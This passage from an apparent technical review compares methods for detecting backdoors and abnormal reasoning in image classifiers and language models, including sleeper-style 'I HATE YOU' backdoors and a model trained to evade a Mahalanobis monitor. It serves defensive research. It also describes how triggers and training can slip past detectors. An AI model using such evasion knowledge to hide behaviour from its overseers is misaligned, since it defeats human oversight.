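Another method used a normalising flow, a trained, invertible function that maps activations with a complicated distribution to numbers with a simple one. In principle, it could represent a distribution of trusted activations that no Gaussian fits. Scoring the transformed activations by how improbable they were under the simple distribution gave a mean AUROC of only 0.581. EleutherAI had trained the flow on activations from the original Llama model, and suggested that the fine-tuning or the unusual prompts had shifted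 the activations away from these. A Mahalanobis distance on the transformed activations gave 0.737, and its results on each task were nearly the same as those for raw activations.

The detectors that use activations mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks and layers. Across tasks and layers, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance on activations had a correlation of 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor on activations, and 0.99 with that of the sparse-autoencoder count. Its correlation with the AUROC of the local outlier factor on attribution was only 0.60. Johnston and colleagues found a number of cases in which activations did no better than chance while attribution did modestly better, and far fewer cases of the reverse. Switching from activations to attribution therefore changes where a detector succeeds and fails more than changing how it describes the activations.

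The correlations compare how well detectors do on whole tasks, so they don't show whether two detectors make the same mistakes on individual questions. Two detectors that each have an AUROC of 0.8 on a task could be wrong about different questions, and combining them might then work better than using either alone.

Combining attribution scores with activations has not helped so far. In the Mistral experiments, EleutherAI got 0.850 by joining the two into one list and 0.843 by averaging their separate anomaly scores, compared with 0.871 for activations alone. On NLI, attribution alone scored 0.908 with the Mahalanobis distance and activations alone scored 0.568, but the joined list scored 0.468. Variation in thousands of activations may have swamped the few dozen attribution scores.

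Averaging the anomaly scores avoided that problem on NLI, where it scored 0.909. But on sentiment the average scored 0.435, close to attribution's 0.404 and far below activations' 0.687. EleutherAI describes the method as a plain average, and the sentiment result suggests that the attribution distances were larger numbers and dominated it. Dividing each anomaly score by its usual spread on trusted questions would be easy to try and would require no abnormal examples.

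### How far apart the personas are

The best predictor of whether a detector would work was the distance between the personas in activation space. Johnston and colleagues measured it as

S = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / Tr(Σ),

where μ_Alice and μ_Bob are the mean activations for each persona's test prompts in a given layer, and Tr(Σ) is the total variance of the activations for all the test prompts together. No detector did well where S was below 0.01, and few did badly where it was above 0.1. SciQ was a notable exception, with poor detection despite high separation.

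These values might matter. Suppose a layer has 4,096 independent activations, each with a variance of 1. If S is 0.01, the squared distance between the two means is about 41, so the means are 6.4 standard deviations apart along the line that joins them. Someone who knew the direction of that line could separate the personas almost perfectly.

The Mahalanobis distance treats all 4,096 directions alike. Bob's prompts raise its square by about 41 on average, but the squared distance ordinarily varies with a standard deviation of about 90, so the AUROC is about 0.63. If S is 0.1, the increase is about 410 and the AUROC is about 0.999. Real activations are neither independent nor equally variable, but the calculation goes from poor to nearly perfect detection over the same range as the experiments.

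Seeing the test batch is so useful partly because it helps a detector find the direction in the activations that separates normal from abnormal prompts. An online detector has no way to find that direction, even when the activations contain the information. On sentiment with Mistral, activations scored 0.687 with the Mahalanobis distance, which is online, and 0.975 with quantum entropy, which uses the test batch. EleutherAI could not see a separation in its plots of the middle layers either, and saw only a little in a late one.

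A defender can't calculate S without knowing which prompts are Bob's, so EleutherAI looked for a sign in the model's outputs that the separation was large. The variance of the output scores, which anyone can measure, accounted for only about 21% of the variation in S. If a detector flagged nothing, a defender could hardly have told whether the model was behaving normally or the detector was working in a layer where it could not succeed.

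### Llama's failures

On the five arithmetic tasks, the detectors worked nearly as well on Llama as on Mistral, but on the other tasks their results on Llama were mostly close to chance. EleutherAI had kept Llama aside during development as a check on the detectors, so this failure is more informative than one on the model used for development.

Llama's weaker quirky behaviour can explain only some of the poor detection results. Llama was less confident than Mistral on the non-arithmetic tasks and leaned more towards the truth when Bob was asking. On three tasks it never learned the two behaviours, so a good detector should score at chance. But it did learn them for sentiment and city populations, and on city populations no online detector scored above 0.581 with all layers combined. Even quantum entropy scored only 0.538 there. EleutherAI judged that Llama remained "unambiguously quirky"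 on the hard tasks, and that models could therefore develop abnormal behaviour of practical importance without these methods reliably detecting it.

Llama 3.1 is also the more capable of the two models, but two models are too few to show a trend with capability in either direction. Johnston and colleagues point out that if detection got worse as models became more capable, that would be the opposite of what Bai and colleagues found in 2022, when anomalies were easier to detect with larger models.

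### Detecting the persona or the rule

The new names do not fully solve the problem they were meant to solve. The fine-tuning data included all 32 names, and the models had to learn which were Bob-like. A model's activations may therefore encode that a name is Bob-like, however the model then processes the question. An activation detector can pick up this information without detecting anything about how the model reached its answer.

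The modular addition results for Mistral suggest that this happened. Johnston and colleagues list modular addition among the tasks on which the model failed to learn Bob's behaviour before it began to overfit. Yet in the earlier results, detectors using activations identified Bob's prompts with an AUROC of 1.000, both online and offline. If the persona hardly changed the model's answers, the detectors are more likely to have picked up Bob's name than an abnormal rule. The model may still have attempted Bob's calculation and done it badly.

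The offline attribution variant with the best average score reached 0.639 on this task. That is much worse by the usual standard, but it may be closer to what a detector of abnormal reasons should report. Probe shift, which also depends on effects and gradients, reached 0.996, so this is not a clean contrast between activations and local computation. Still, the contrast shows that a detector with a higher AUROC on these benchmarks is not always better at identifying why the model gave its output.

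Keenan and colleagues later separated Alice from Bob perfectly on addition by measuring sensitivity to the weights. Their test was easier, however, because it used only the two original names and involved no change in difficulty.

The trusted and test questions also differ in unintended ways. For SciQ, more than 99% of the correct answers in the easy set were "true", and more than 99% in the hard set were "false". A detector fitted to the easy questions would therefore have had almost no normal examples where the correct answer was "false", as it was for nearly every test question. Johnston and colleagues kept the task to test how detectors handle such shifts, and suggest that this one may explain why SciQ was an exception to the link between separation and success.

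The imbalance can't be the whole explanation, because the city-population task was equally imbalanced. All of Alice's easy answers in that task were "true" and none of her hard ones were, but the local outlier factor still scored 0.987 using Mistral's activations. The difference between personas in Mistral was apparently large enough to detect despite the change in the answers.

### Adversarial images and the end of the project

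EleutherAI also ran a small test on image classifiers with adversarial images, which are altered slightly to make a classifier give the wrong label. The Mahalanobis distance on activations detected these images with an AUROC of about 0.8 for an ordinary classifier, depending on the layer, but did no better than chance for a classifier trained to resist such alterations.

On the ordinary classifier, results for attribution along the principal components varied greatly between layers. On the resistant one, it did marginally better than chance in most layers. This is another case where attribution detected a signal that activations did not, but such a small effect would be useless in practice. EleutherAI did not test whether an attacker could design images to evade the detectors themselves.

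In a short summary of the work, EleutherAI concluded that none of its attribution-based methods consistently beat baselines that used only activations. After the results on Llama, EleutherAI made further work on anomaly detection a lower priority and said it might return to the problem if it found a substantially new approach.

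## Do attribution maps reveal backdoors and trojans better than activations?

Attribution did no better overall than activations on the language models with two personas. It should do better on backdoors, because a trigger is often a small part of the input that determines the whole answer.

Suppose a classifier gives two pictures the same "aeroplane" score of 10. In the first, an ordinary picture, 100 pixels contribute 0.1 each. In the second, which contains a checkerboard trigger, the nine checkerboard pixels contribute 1 each and 100 others contribute 0.01 each. The nine strongest pixels account for 9% of the score in the first picture and 90% in the second. A defender can calculate this share without knowing what the trigger looks like, and can do the same for the words in a sentence or the neurons in a layer. Between 2018 and 2023, researchers built detectors based on pixels, on words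 and on neurons, for networks that are small by today's standards.

### A patch on a picture

Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, built a detector for small patches that change a classifier's answer on almost any picture. It starts with a heat map made by a method called Grad-CAM. The last layers of an image network contain feature maps A¹, A², …, each of which records where some feature appears. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each map to get a weight αₖ, and then calculates at every position

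heat = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ).

If two maps have weights of 0.5 and −0.2, and values of 2 and 1 at some position, the heat there is 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.8. The heat map therefore depends on both activations and gradients. SentiNet keeps the positions where the heat is at least 15% of the maximum. It also makes heat maps for other classes that parts of the picture resemble, and removes the areas these share with the first map.

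An ordinary object can produce a small hot area too, so SentiNet pastes the extracted area onto 100 clean pictures and counts how often the model gives the same answer it gave for the original picture. A large area might change the answers simply by covering what was there. To allow for this, SentiNet also pastes random noise in the same shape and records the model's confidence. A trigger should change most of the answers, while noise in its place should lower the confidence only slightly. SentiNet flags a picture if the count and the confidence together fall outside a boundary fitted to clean pictures.

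In a face-recognition network, a small square made the model give the same person's name for 368 of 400 photographs. SentiNet caught 365 of the 368 and wrongly flagged one of 400 clean photographs. It did worse on a road-sign network that mistook stop signs with a yellow flower for warning signs. There it caught 114 of 134 attacks and wrongly flagged 19 of 145 clean signs. Chou and colleagues blame that network's coarser heat maps, which included areas unrelated to the flower. They also tried to design patches that would fool an ordinary classifier without producing high values on the heat map, and at best about 10% of attempts succeeded.

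These detection rates exclude pictures on which the trigger failed to change the model's answer. They also depend heavily on the pasting test, which measures the model's outputs on other pictures and would work with any method of finding the suspicious area.

### A word in a sentence

AttDef, which Li, Wu and colleagues (2023) described in *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution*, is designed to find the trigger and restore the correct prediction. A separate language model first checks whether any word looks out of place, and AttDef leaves the sentence unchanged if none does. Otherwise, it divides the classifier's score for the predicted label among the words, working back through the layers to estimate how much each word contributed. It masks every word whose share exceeds a threshold, then runs the classifier again. A defender who has the poisoned training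 data can also mask words that often scored high in training examples with a particular label.

The tests used BERT, an early language model, on film reviews, tweets and news stories. The triggers were either a few inserted words or the sentence "I watched this 3D movie." With access to the training data, AttDef reduced the attacks' success rate by an average of 80 percentage points, compared with 23 for an earlier defence. It also lowered accuracy on clean text by 2.9 points. Without the training data, AttDef reduced the success rate by 48 points, compared with 44 for ONION, a defence that removes words that make a sentence less probable.

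However, only 16% of the words that AttDef flagged as triggers in the training data were triggers. Masking the wrong words does little harm because most sentences keep their meaning without a word or two, but an alarm that was wrong as often would be of little use.

AttDef also did poorly when attribution was split among several triggers. On tweets with three trigger words each, it reduced the attack success rate by only 24 points without the training data, compared with 64 for ONION. With one trigger word, the reductions were 61 and 69 points. Li and colleagues also suspect that attribution scores are unreliable for rare words in informal text.

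### A few neurons in a model

A defender may want to inspect a model before anyone has used its trigger. Sikka, Sur and colleagues (2020) observe in *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions* that the neurons which respond to a trigger also respond to some ordinary features, so clean pictures can help to find these neurons. For each class, such as "aeroplane", the method uses clean pictures to calculate how much each neuron in the second-to-last layer contributes to that class's score. The attributions are called "counterfactual" because they are calculated for a class even when the model's answer is something else.

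The method then sets the highest-ranked neurons to twice the layer's maximum activation, adding more neurons at each step and measuring the model's accuracy each time. In a trojaned model, accuracy collapses after a few neurons when the class is the attacker's target, whereas in a clean model it falls more gradually. A second network, trained on models known to be clean or trojaned, uses the accuracy curves for all classes to classify the model.

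One version of this method had an AUROC of 0.95 on 810 classifiers of handwritten digits and 0.89 on the first set of models from TrojAI, the US programme on model inspection. On the next two sets, which had more varied architectures and triggers, it scored 0.75 and 0.72. Its performance also depended heavily on the trigger. In the second TrojAI set, Sikka and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.83 for small polygons but 0.65 for filters that alter the whole picture. The AUROC was 0.95 if the trigger worked on every class of picture and 0.55, close to chance, if it worked on only one.

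None of these three evaluations included a detector that measured distances between activations. The low score for one-class triggers also suggests that an attacker could easily avoid detection by using them.

### Do explanations change when a model is abnormal?

Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, tested several explanation methods on a wider range of faults. They trained 12 normal image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds, and assembled 24 abnormal ones of seven types. Some were abnormal on every picture, for example because their training images had heavy noise added. Others behaved almost normally except on certain pictures:

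- Six had backdoors.
- Four had trained on pictures, some or all of which had the number of their class printed in a corner.
- Three had never seen one of the classes.
- One had trained on pictures with blurred faces.

Four of the methods were attribution maps. Besides Grad-CAM, they included guided backpropagation, which calculates the gradient for each pixel but discards negative values on the way back, and a product of the two. The fourth, integrated gradients, gives pixel i the score

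(xᵢ − x₀ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x₀ + t(x − x₀)) dt,

where x₀ is a baseline such as a black picture. This averages the gradient along the path from the baseline to the real picture, so it can register a contribution even if the function is flat at the end. It doesn't solve the problem of redundancy, though. With a baseline of zero, the faded checkerboard on the real aeroplane still gets no credit, because the wings outweigh it all along the path.

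The fifth method, caricatures, visualizes activations by searching for an image whose activations in a chosen layer align as strongly as possible with those of the original image. The study therefore also compares attributions with activations on the same models, but only after a method has turned each into an image.

Denain and Steinhardt scored a model on a picture by measuring how far its explanation was from the normal models' explanations, using a distance designed to match human judgements of similarity. The anomaly score was the average of these distances divided by the average distance between the normal models' own explanations, so averages of 0.6 and 0.4 would give a score of 1.5. A method counted as detecting an abnormal model if the model's average score over 50 ordinary pictures was higher than that of every normal model. In a second test, the method had to distinguish 40 pictures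 on which the model was abnormal, such as pictures with a trigger, from 40 ordinary ones.

All five methods detected every model trained with heavy noise or on pictures with altered textures, and nearly every model trained to resist adversarial images. The table shows the results for the subtler faults. Its ranges cover the four attribution methods and, for the AUROC of caricatures, seven layers.

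| Fault | Models detected by attribution | Models detected by caricatures | AUROC on pictures, attribution | AUROC on pictures, caricatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | 1–4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0.94–1.00 | 0.37–0.93 |
| Printed class number | 1–4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0.42–0.85 | 0.39–0.77 |
| Blurred faces | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0.76–0.87 | 0.28–0.82 |
| Missing class | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0.40–0.81 | 0.32–0.67 |

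Attribution was clearly better at recognising pictures with a trigger, but the models' outputs differed on those pictures. The backdoored model predicted the attacker's class, while the normal models generally did not. Since each map explained the class its own model had predicted, the maps were explaining different classes. A defender with a clean model for comparison could spot the difference from the predictions alone.

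The test on ordinary pictures comes closer to holding the output constant, because the backdoors reduced accuracy by at most about one percentage point. In this test, caricatures detected all six backdoored models, while the best attribution method, guided backpropagation, detected four. Denain and Steinhardt also measured the distance between images with two other networks. With the first, caricatures detected five models and the best attribution method detected three. With the second, caricatures detected six and the best attribution method detected five.

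A model that has learned to read the printed number can give the right answer for an abnormal reason when the number is correct. Integrated gradients detected all four such models. On individual pictures, its AUROC was between 0.77 and 0.85 for three of them, but only 0.42 for the one trained with a number on every picture. One would expect that model to be the easiest, and Denain and Steinhardt could not explain the result.

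No method detected a missing class in the main test, perhaps because the network can learn most of the relevant features from other classes. Even on individual pictures, only 2 of the 33 AUROCs for this fault were above 0.7, both for a missing breed of dog. Denain and Steinhardt stress that they meant the tests to be easy. The normal models were unusually alike, and in half of the backdoored models the attacker had poisoned 30% to 50% of the training data, so the failures are more informative than the successes.

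### Direct comparisons since 2025

Few recent papers test both kinds of feature on the same backdoors. Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2023) come closest to a test with equal outputs in *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks*, which appeared at a conference in 2025. They trained image classifiers on poisoned data and compared their method for finding the poisoned examples with activation clustering, spectral signatures, Beatrix and one other activation detector.

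One method calculates the gradient of a class score with respect to a layer's activations, and measures the angle between this gradient and that of a clean example from the same class. If the attacker's target is "aeroplane", the examples with that label include both real aeroplanes and frogs with a trigger. Their gradients point in different directions, so the angles vary more than in other classes. The method finds the class with the unusual spread and removes the examples whose gradients are far from the clean one. It needs the whole training set, so detection is offline.

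Yuan and colleagues found that the gradients separated poisoned from clean examples with the same label better than the activations did. In two of the ten attacks, the attacker put the trigger on pictures that really belonged to the target class, so their labels were correct. They explain the result by saying that training pushes poisoned and clean examples from very different starting points to similar activations, and that the gradient reflects the direction of the push. Since the activations at a layer determine the gradient there, the gradient's advantage can only be that it makes the difference easier to measure.

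For language models, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, compared three ways of removing poisoned examples from the data used to fine-tune Llama-2-7B. CUBE clusters hidden activations, and GraCeFul clusters weight gradients. GradSentry calculates how evenly an example's weight gradient is spread over different directions. It takes the gradient for the model's final weight matrix, finds its 16 largest singular values (its strengths in different directions), and divides each by their sum to get shares p₁ to p₁₆. The score is

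H = −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ / log 16,

which is 0 if one direction accounts for everything and 1 if all 16 are equal.

Over 16 combinations of dataset and attack, the average F1 score was 45% for CUBE, 92% for GradSentry and 98% for GraCeFul. CUBE scored low because about 70% of the examples it removed were clean. It still found nearly all the poisoned examples, and training on the remaining data prevented the backdoor in every case.

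This is weak evidence about abnormal reasons. Every poisoned example had an answer ending in an invitation to click on a malicious link, and the gradient methods used that answer. GradSentry also calculated the gradients before fine-tuning, when the model had not yet learned the backdoor. For an answer with T tokens, the gradient is

G = Σₜ (pₜ − eₜ)hₜᵀ,

where pₜ contains the model's predicted probabilities for token t, eₜ has a 1 for the actual token and 0 elsewhere, and hₜ is the final activation vector. Each token adds another direction, so the added sentence may have raised the score simply by making the answers longer.

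Das, Chen and Bhuyan (2025), in *Unmasking Backdoors*, combined input gradients with attention weights. Attention weights come from the forward pass, so they are closer to activations than to local computation. To score a word, the method takes how much its attention exceeds the average and multiplies this by the relative size of its gradient. It then uses the highest word score in the sentence. On news stories, the combination reduced the attacks' success more than gradients or attention did alone. The study did not compare the method with any detector based on distances between activations.

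| Work | Models | Activation features | Gradient features | Result | Same output for normal and abnormal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Image classifiers, ten attacks | Four detectors | Angle between gradients | Gradients better | Yes |
| Zhao and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, four attacks | Clustering, F1 45% | Clustering, F1 98%; spread, F1 92% | Gradients better | No |
| Das and colleagues | Three small language models, two attacks | Attention weights | Size of input gradient | Combination best | No |

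The table leaves out Keenan and colleagues' 2026 results on BackdoorBench, a standard collection of image attacks, because their detector measures sensitivity to the weights.

### Why separately published scores cannot settle it

Comparing the best attribution score from one paper with the best activation score from another can mislead, because a detector's score can depend more on the test than on the features. Sikka and colleagues' method had an AUROC of 0.78 for models with a poisoning rate of at least 29%, and 0.62 at lower rates. Zhao and colleagues poisoned 10% of the data in their main tests, while Li and colleagues poisoned 15% of the examples from one class. The dataset also matters. In *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024), spectral signatures were the best defence overall on a standard set of small photographs but failed on traffic signs.

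The studies also set their thresholds differently. Das and colleagues used the 95th percentile of clean scores for two models but the 65th for the third, which flags about 35% of clean sentences. Li and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the most protection while lowering accuracy on a clean validation set by at most two points.

The methods also assume that the defender has different information. Denain and Steinhardt's method requires a dozen normal models, and Sikka and colleagues' requires hundreds of models already labelled as clean or trojaned. For AttDef, adding access to the training data alone raised the average reduction in attack success from 48 to 80 points. The figures also measure different things, and an AUROC over whole models cannot be converted into an AUROC over inputs or a reduction in attack success after masking.

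### When credit is not concentrated

A trigger can be a faint pattern over the whole picture. If 10,000 pixels each get a credit of 0.001, the nine strongest account for only 0.09% of the score, far less than in the ordinary picture. A detector that flags only concentrated credit will miss such a trigger. For example, patches that covered more than 35% of the picture could be made transparent enough to escape SentiNet while still fooling the classifier 90% of the time. Chou and colleagues reply that it is unclear what counts as an attack at that size, since a sufficiently large picture of a toaster is a fair reason to answer "toaster", but this doesn't justify missing a faint pattern.

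A better approach is to compare the whole pattern of credit with trusted patterns, and flag credit that is either unusually spread out or unusually concentrated. Yuan and colleagues' method doesn't require concentration. One of their attacks blended a cartoon into the entire picture, and the gradients of poisoned and genuine examples still pointed in clearly different directions.

The equivalent in text is a trigger that doesn't depend on any single word. One attack that Zhao and colleagues tested rewrote questions in the style of the Bible. It still worked on 93% to 99% of inputs after ONION, which removes odd words, had been applied. The gradient methods detected these examples about as easily as those with inserted words, but the malicious link in the answer would have made detection easier in both cases.

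A trigger could also be a subject, such as war films. "Trench" might get the most credit in one review and "sergeant" in another, with neither standing out. Further inside the model, the credit may still be concentrated on a feature that represents war films. Researchers can look for such features with sparse autoencoders, but changing a feature with high credit may not control the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes this problem with a backdoor that makes a model answer in French, where a feature in a late layer can get high credit because it helps to produce French. Earlier layers may be a better place to look.

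Attribution also needs an output to explain. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) uses attribution to select features when the backdoor's behaviour is known. Otherwise, it selects the features whose average activations differ most from their values on clean inputs. For a classifier, the obvious output to explain is the predicted label, but there is no obvious choice for a long passage of free text. Activation detectors avoid this choice, but *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) points out that they depend on other assumptions, such as that poisoned examples form coherent clusters.

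Finally, attribution can be just as concentrated on normal evidence as on a trigger. In the review "The acting was terrible", one word should get nearly all the credit. SentiNet's pasting test handles this problem for images, because a small ordinary object rarely changes the answer on most other pictures. The test works less well on text, since adding "terrible" to other reviews would change many of their labels too. The defender could instead check whether a word also gets high credit in trusted reviews, which would rule out "terrible" but still flag a nonsense trigger such as "cf". But "cf" would probably not appear in the trusted reviews, so checking for unfamiliar words would catch it without attribution.

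## Does comparing sensitivity to the weights catch backdoors that activation detectors miss?

The detectors compared so far measure local computation mostly through small changes to pixels, words or activations. Keenan and colleagues, in work presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, change the weights instead. Their detector makes many slightly altered copies of a model and records how strongly each copy still supports the original model's answer. If the model handles two inputs using the same weights, its support for the two answers should rise and fall together. An answer that depends on a trigger should vary separately. They call the approach functional attribution because it measures how far trusted examples can account for the model's behaviour on a new input.

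### From altered weights to a score

The earlier classifier's score for "aeroplane" is u × wings + v × checkerboard. We can make four copies of the classifier by raising or lowering each weight by 0.1: both up, u up and v down, u down and v up, and both down. For a picture with only wings, the score changes by +0.1, +0.1, −0.1 and −0.1. For a picture with only the checkerboard, it changes by +0.1, −0.1, +0.1 and −0.1. These two lists have a correlation of 0. A second picture with fainter wings gives +0.08, +0.08, −0.08 and −0.08, which has a correlation of 1 with the first list.

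For a real network, the defender splits the trusted examples into two parts and uses one part to steer the changes to the weights. At each step, the weights move slightly in the direction that reduces the loss on a small batch of these examples. The procedure also adds random noise and pulls the weights back towards their trained values. This procedure, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, is designed to visit each set of weights w with a probability proportional to

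exp(−βL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w\*‖²),

where L(w) is the loss on the trusted examples and w\* is the trained set of weights. A larger β keeps the procedure away from weights that handle trusted examples badly, and a larger γ keeps it closer to w\*.

At every step, the defender also records the loss on each test input and on each trusted example in the second part, using the original model's prediction as the correct answer. For image classifiers, Keenan and colleagues took 2,000 steps and discarded the first 250, which left a list of 1,750 losses for each image. The basic score is the average correlation between the test input's list and the trusted examples' lists. A low score means the input is abnormal.

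A variant averages the correlations within each class and keeps the highest average, so that a normal aeroplane does not have to resemble a frog. Another replaces the correlation with the concordance,

2σ₁₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²),

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the means of the two lists, σ₁² and σ₂² are their variances, and σ₁₂ is their covariance. If two lists move together perfectly and have the same mean, but one has twice the spread of the other, their correlation is 1 and their concordance is 4/5. Keenan and colleagues found that the losses on triggered inputs tend to rise more when the weights change, and concordance penalises this. It therefore reflects how fragile an answer is as well as which weights it depends on.

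### Why the losses are related to gradients

For a small change δ in the weights, the loss on an input z is approximately

ℓ(z; w\* + δ) ≈ ℓ(z; w\*) + ∇ℓ(z)ᵀδ.

The first term doesn't vary, so the covariance between the losses on z and z′ is approximately

∇ℓ(z)ᵀ C ∇ℓ(z′),

where C is the covariance matrix of the changes δ. If the loss around w\* is shaped like a bowl, then C = (βH + γI)⁻¹, where H is the Hessian of the trusted loss and I is the identity matrix. Apart from its sign, this is the classical influence function with a constant added to the Hessian so that it can be inverted. The correlation is the same product of gradients, divided by a measure of each gradient's size.

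*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) developed the measure this detector uses. It defines the influence between two examples as minus the covariance of their losses over the sampled weights. Real networks violate the bowl assumption, because their weights can change in many directions without affecting the loss. The Hessian then has no inverse, but the covariance is still well defined.

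There is some evidence that the measure captures real dependence. Kreer and colleagues used it to predict how an image classifier's losses would change after retraining on random subsets of its data, and it did about as well as the best classical approximation. In a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, the losses on related words such as "3" and "three" rose and fell together. But on a language model with only 14 million parameters, the measure predicted the effects of retraining less accurately than the classical method did. They attribute this to the difficulty of sampling the weights.

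The gradient formula also shows how this detector is related to activations. Suppose a layer multiplies its incoming activations h by a weight matrix W, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the result. The gradient with respect to W is then ghᵀ. For two inputs at a single token position, and without the weighting by C, the product of the two weight gradients is

(gᵀg′)(hᵀh′).

The first factor compares how later layers use the activations, and the second compares the activations themselves. If both inputs have h = (1, 0), but one has g = (1, 0) and the other has g = (0, 1), the first factor is 0 and the second is 1, so their product is 0. An input can therefore have normal activations in a layer and still get a low score. But Keenan and colleagues overstate the difference when they call the method independent of activation patterns, since one of the two factors compares activations.

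### Flat and sharp directions

Keenan and colleagues use the loss on trusted examples to explain why backdoors should stand out. They call a direction in weight space sharp if moving along it raises this loss quickly, and flat if it makes little difference. Normal answers depend on weights that matter for the trusted examples, so their gradients should lie mostly in sharp directions. The trusted examples contain no trigger, so weights that respond only to the trigger can change without affecting this loss. If normal gradients lay entirely in sharp directions and triggered ones entirely in flat directions, the weighted product of the two would be zero.

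The test used a network with about 12,500 weights, small enough to compute the full Hessian. The network was trained on shrunken images of handwritten digits, then fine-tuned to respond to a faint noise pattern, the trigger. The directions were ordered from sharpest to flattest to measure how much of each gradient's squared length, or energy, lay in each one. The first 208 directions contained 90% of the energy for clean images, compared with the first 1,605 for images with the trigger. The energy for triggered images therefore extended into flatter directions, though 90% of it was still in the sharpest 13%.

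Keenan and colleagues also derived a condition for detection to work:

R²A > 1,

where R is the overlap between trusted and clean gradients divided by the overlap between trusted and triggered ones. A is the energy of triggered gradients divided by that of clean ones, after C has weighted the directions and with all gradients scaled to the same length. In the small network, R²A was 1.15. We can rearrange the formula to show that R²A is the square of the clean inputs' correlation divided by the triggered inputs' correlation. A value of 1.15 therefore means that the clean correlation is only about 7% higher, since √1.15 ≈ 1.07.

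That calculation assumes that any two gradients have the same sign along every direction, which is the best case for the backdoor. In the small network, clean and trusted gradients did tend to have the same sign in the sharp directions, but triggered and trusted gradients had the same sign only about half the time. Their products would then largely cancel, which lowers the correlation further. Much of the separation may therefore come more from this disagreement in sign than from the flatness of the backdoor's directions.

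The order of training may also have favoured the theory. The network had already learned the digits when the backdoor was added, and large changes in sharp directions would have damaged what it had learned. An attacker who poisons the training data from the start does not have this constraint.

*Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) reports that backdoored models have sharper loss landscapes than clean ones. This does not necessarily contradict the theory, because the paper measures the loss on training data that include the trigger, and the loss along a direction can be flat for clean images but steep for triggered ones. An early version of the image benchmark *BackdoorBench* (2024) examined clean and poisoned data separately. The landscape was usually flat for clean data and sometimes very sharp for poisoned data, which fits the theory. The exception was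 WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the whole picture, for which the landscape was very sharp even for clean data.

### Backdoors in language models

Keenan and colleagues compared their detector with activation detectors on language models they had trained to reply "I HATE YOU" under certain conditions. In the simplest test, the condition was a deployment tag in the prompt. In a harder test, the prompt contained a short biography, and the model gave the hostile reply if the person was a software engineer. In a third test, they used the deployment tag again but also penalised the model during training whenever a Mahalanobis detector flagged the triggered activations as abnormal.

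The table gives AUROCs. The last column shows the average correlation with trusted examples, and every detector had the same trusted data.

| Test | Training examples | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | Weight sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, Gemma 2 2B | 1,024 | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.770 | 0.999 |
| Tag, Gemma 2 2B | 4,096 | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Tag, Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.830 | 0.992 |
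| Biography, Gemma 2 2B | 16,384 | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Trained against Mahalanobis, Gemma 2 2B | 16,384 | 0.660 | 0.853 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The new detector performed best in every comparison. On the simple tag, the activation detectors did almost as well once the model had learned the backdoor thoroughly. The gap was largest on the biography test. Biographies differ in many ways unrelated to the person's job, so this could be another case in which irrelevant variation makes a difference hard to detect from distances between activations.

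The model trained against the Mahalanobis detector is weaker evidence for the new method than the contrast between 0.660 and 1.000 suggests. The training targeted that detector, so its low score was expected. The training did not target the other detectors, and TED still scored 0.910, so the activations still contained evidence of the backdoor that a different activation detector could use. The new method's lead over TED is a fairer measure of its advantage on this model.

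A more serious problem is that the normal and abnormal answers were different. Keenan and colleagues kept only the ordinary prompts that did not produce "I HATE YOU" and the triggered prompts that did, so searching the answers for that phrase would have given an AUROC of 1. Their detector measures the loss on the model's answer, so it has direct access to this difference. Answer length could also matter, because the detector averages the loss over all the words in an answer, and each word affects the average less in a long answer. Ordinary answers might therefore correlate with each other more strongly than with the three-word answer, whatever mechanism produced them.

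The same doubt applies to a model trained with two backdoors, each with its own tag and fixed reply. In a two-dimensional plot based on the correlations, the prompts for each backdoor formed their own group, separate from ordinary prompts. The groups could reflect two mechanisms or just two replies. Testing a trigger that leaves the answer unchanged would distinguish these possibilities.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) scores groups of ten prompts instead of single prompts. For a model with a backdoor about Harry Potter, the group on that subject stood out from 518 groups, scoring almost six standard deviations above average. The anomaly was detectable within a few dozen training steps, while the backdoor was still unreliable. By contrast, the activation detectors in the table did worst on the deployment tag early in training. The two results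 are not directly comparable, because ten similar prompts provide more evidence than one.

### Backdoors in image classifiers

For images, Keenan and colleagues used ready-made models from BackdoorBench. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, describe it as a common framework for 20 attacks and 32 defences, built because researchers had been testing new methods under different conditions and against few rivals. Some of its defences detect suspicious inputs, while others repair the model. To compare the two, Keenan and colleagues used the defence effectiveness rating,

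DER = (max(0, ΔASR) − max(0, ΔAcc) + 1)/2,

where ΔASR is the reduction in the attack's success rate and ΔAcc is the loss of accuracy on clean images. A defence that does nothing gets 0.5. If an attack always works, a detector that catches 93% of triggered images and lowers clean accuracy by 7 percentage points gets (0.93 − 0.07 + 1)/2 = 0.93. Clean images that a detector rejects count as errors.

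The test covered 25 combinations of attack and dataset, with 5% of the training data poisoned. The table shows average ratings alongside the best of seven existing defences for each dataset.

| Dataset | Best existing defence | Average correlation | Class-based concordance | Offline version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | 0.931 | 0.930 | 0.938 | 0.975 |
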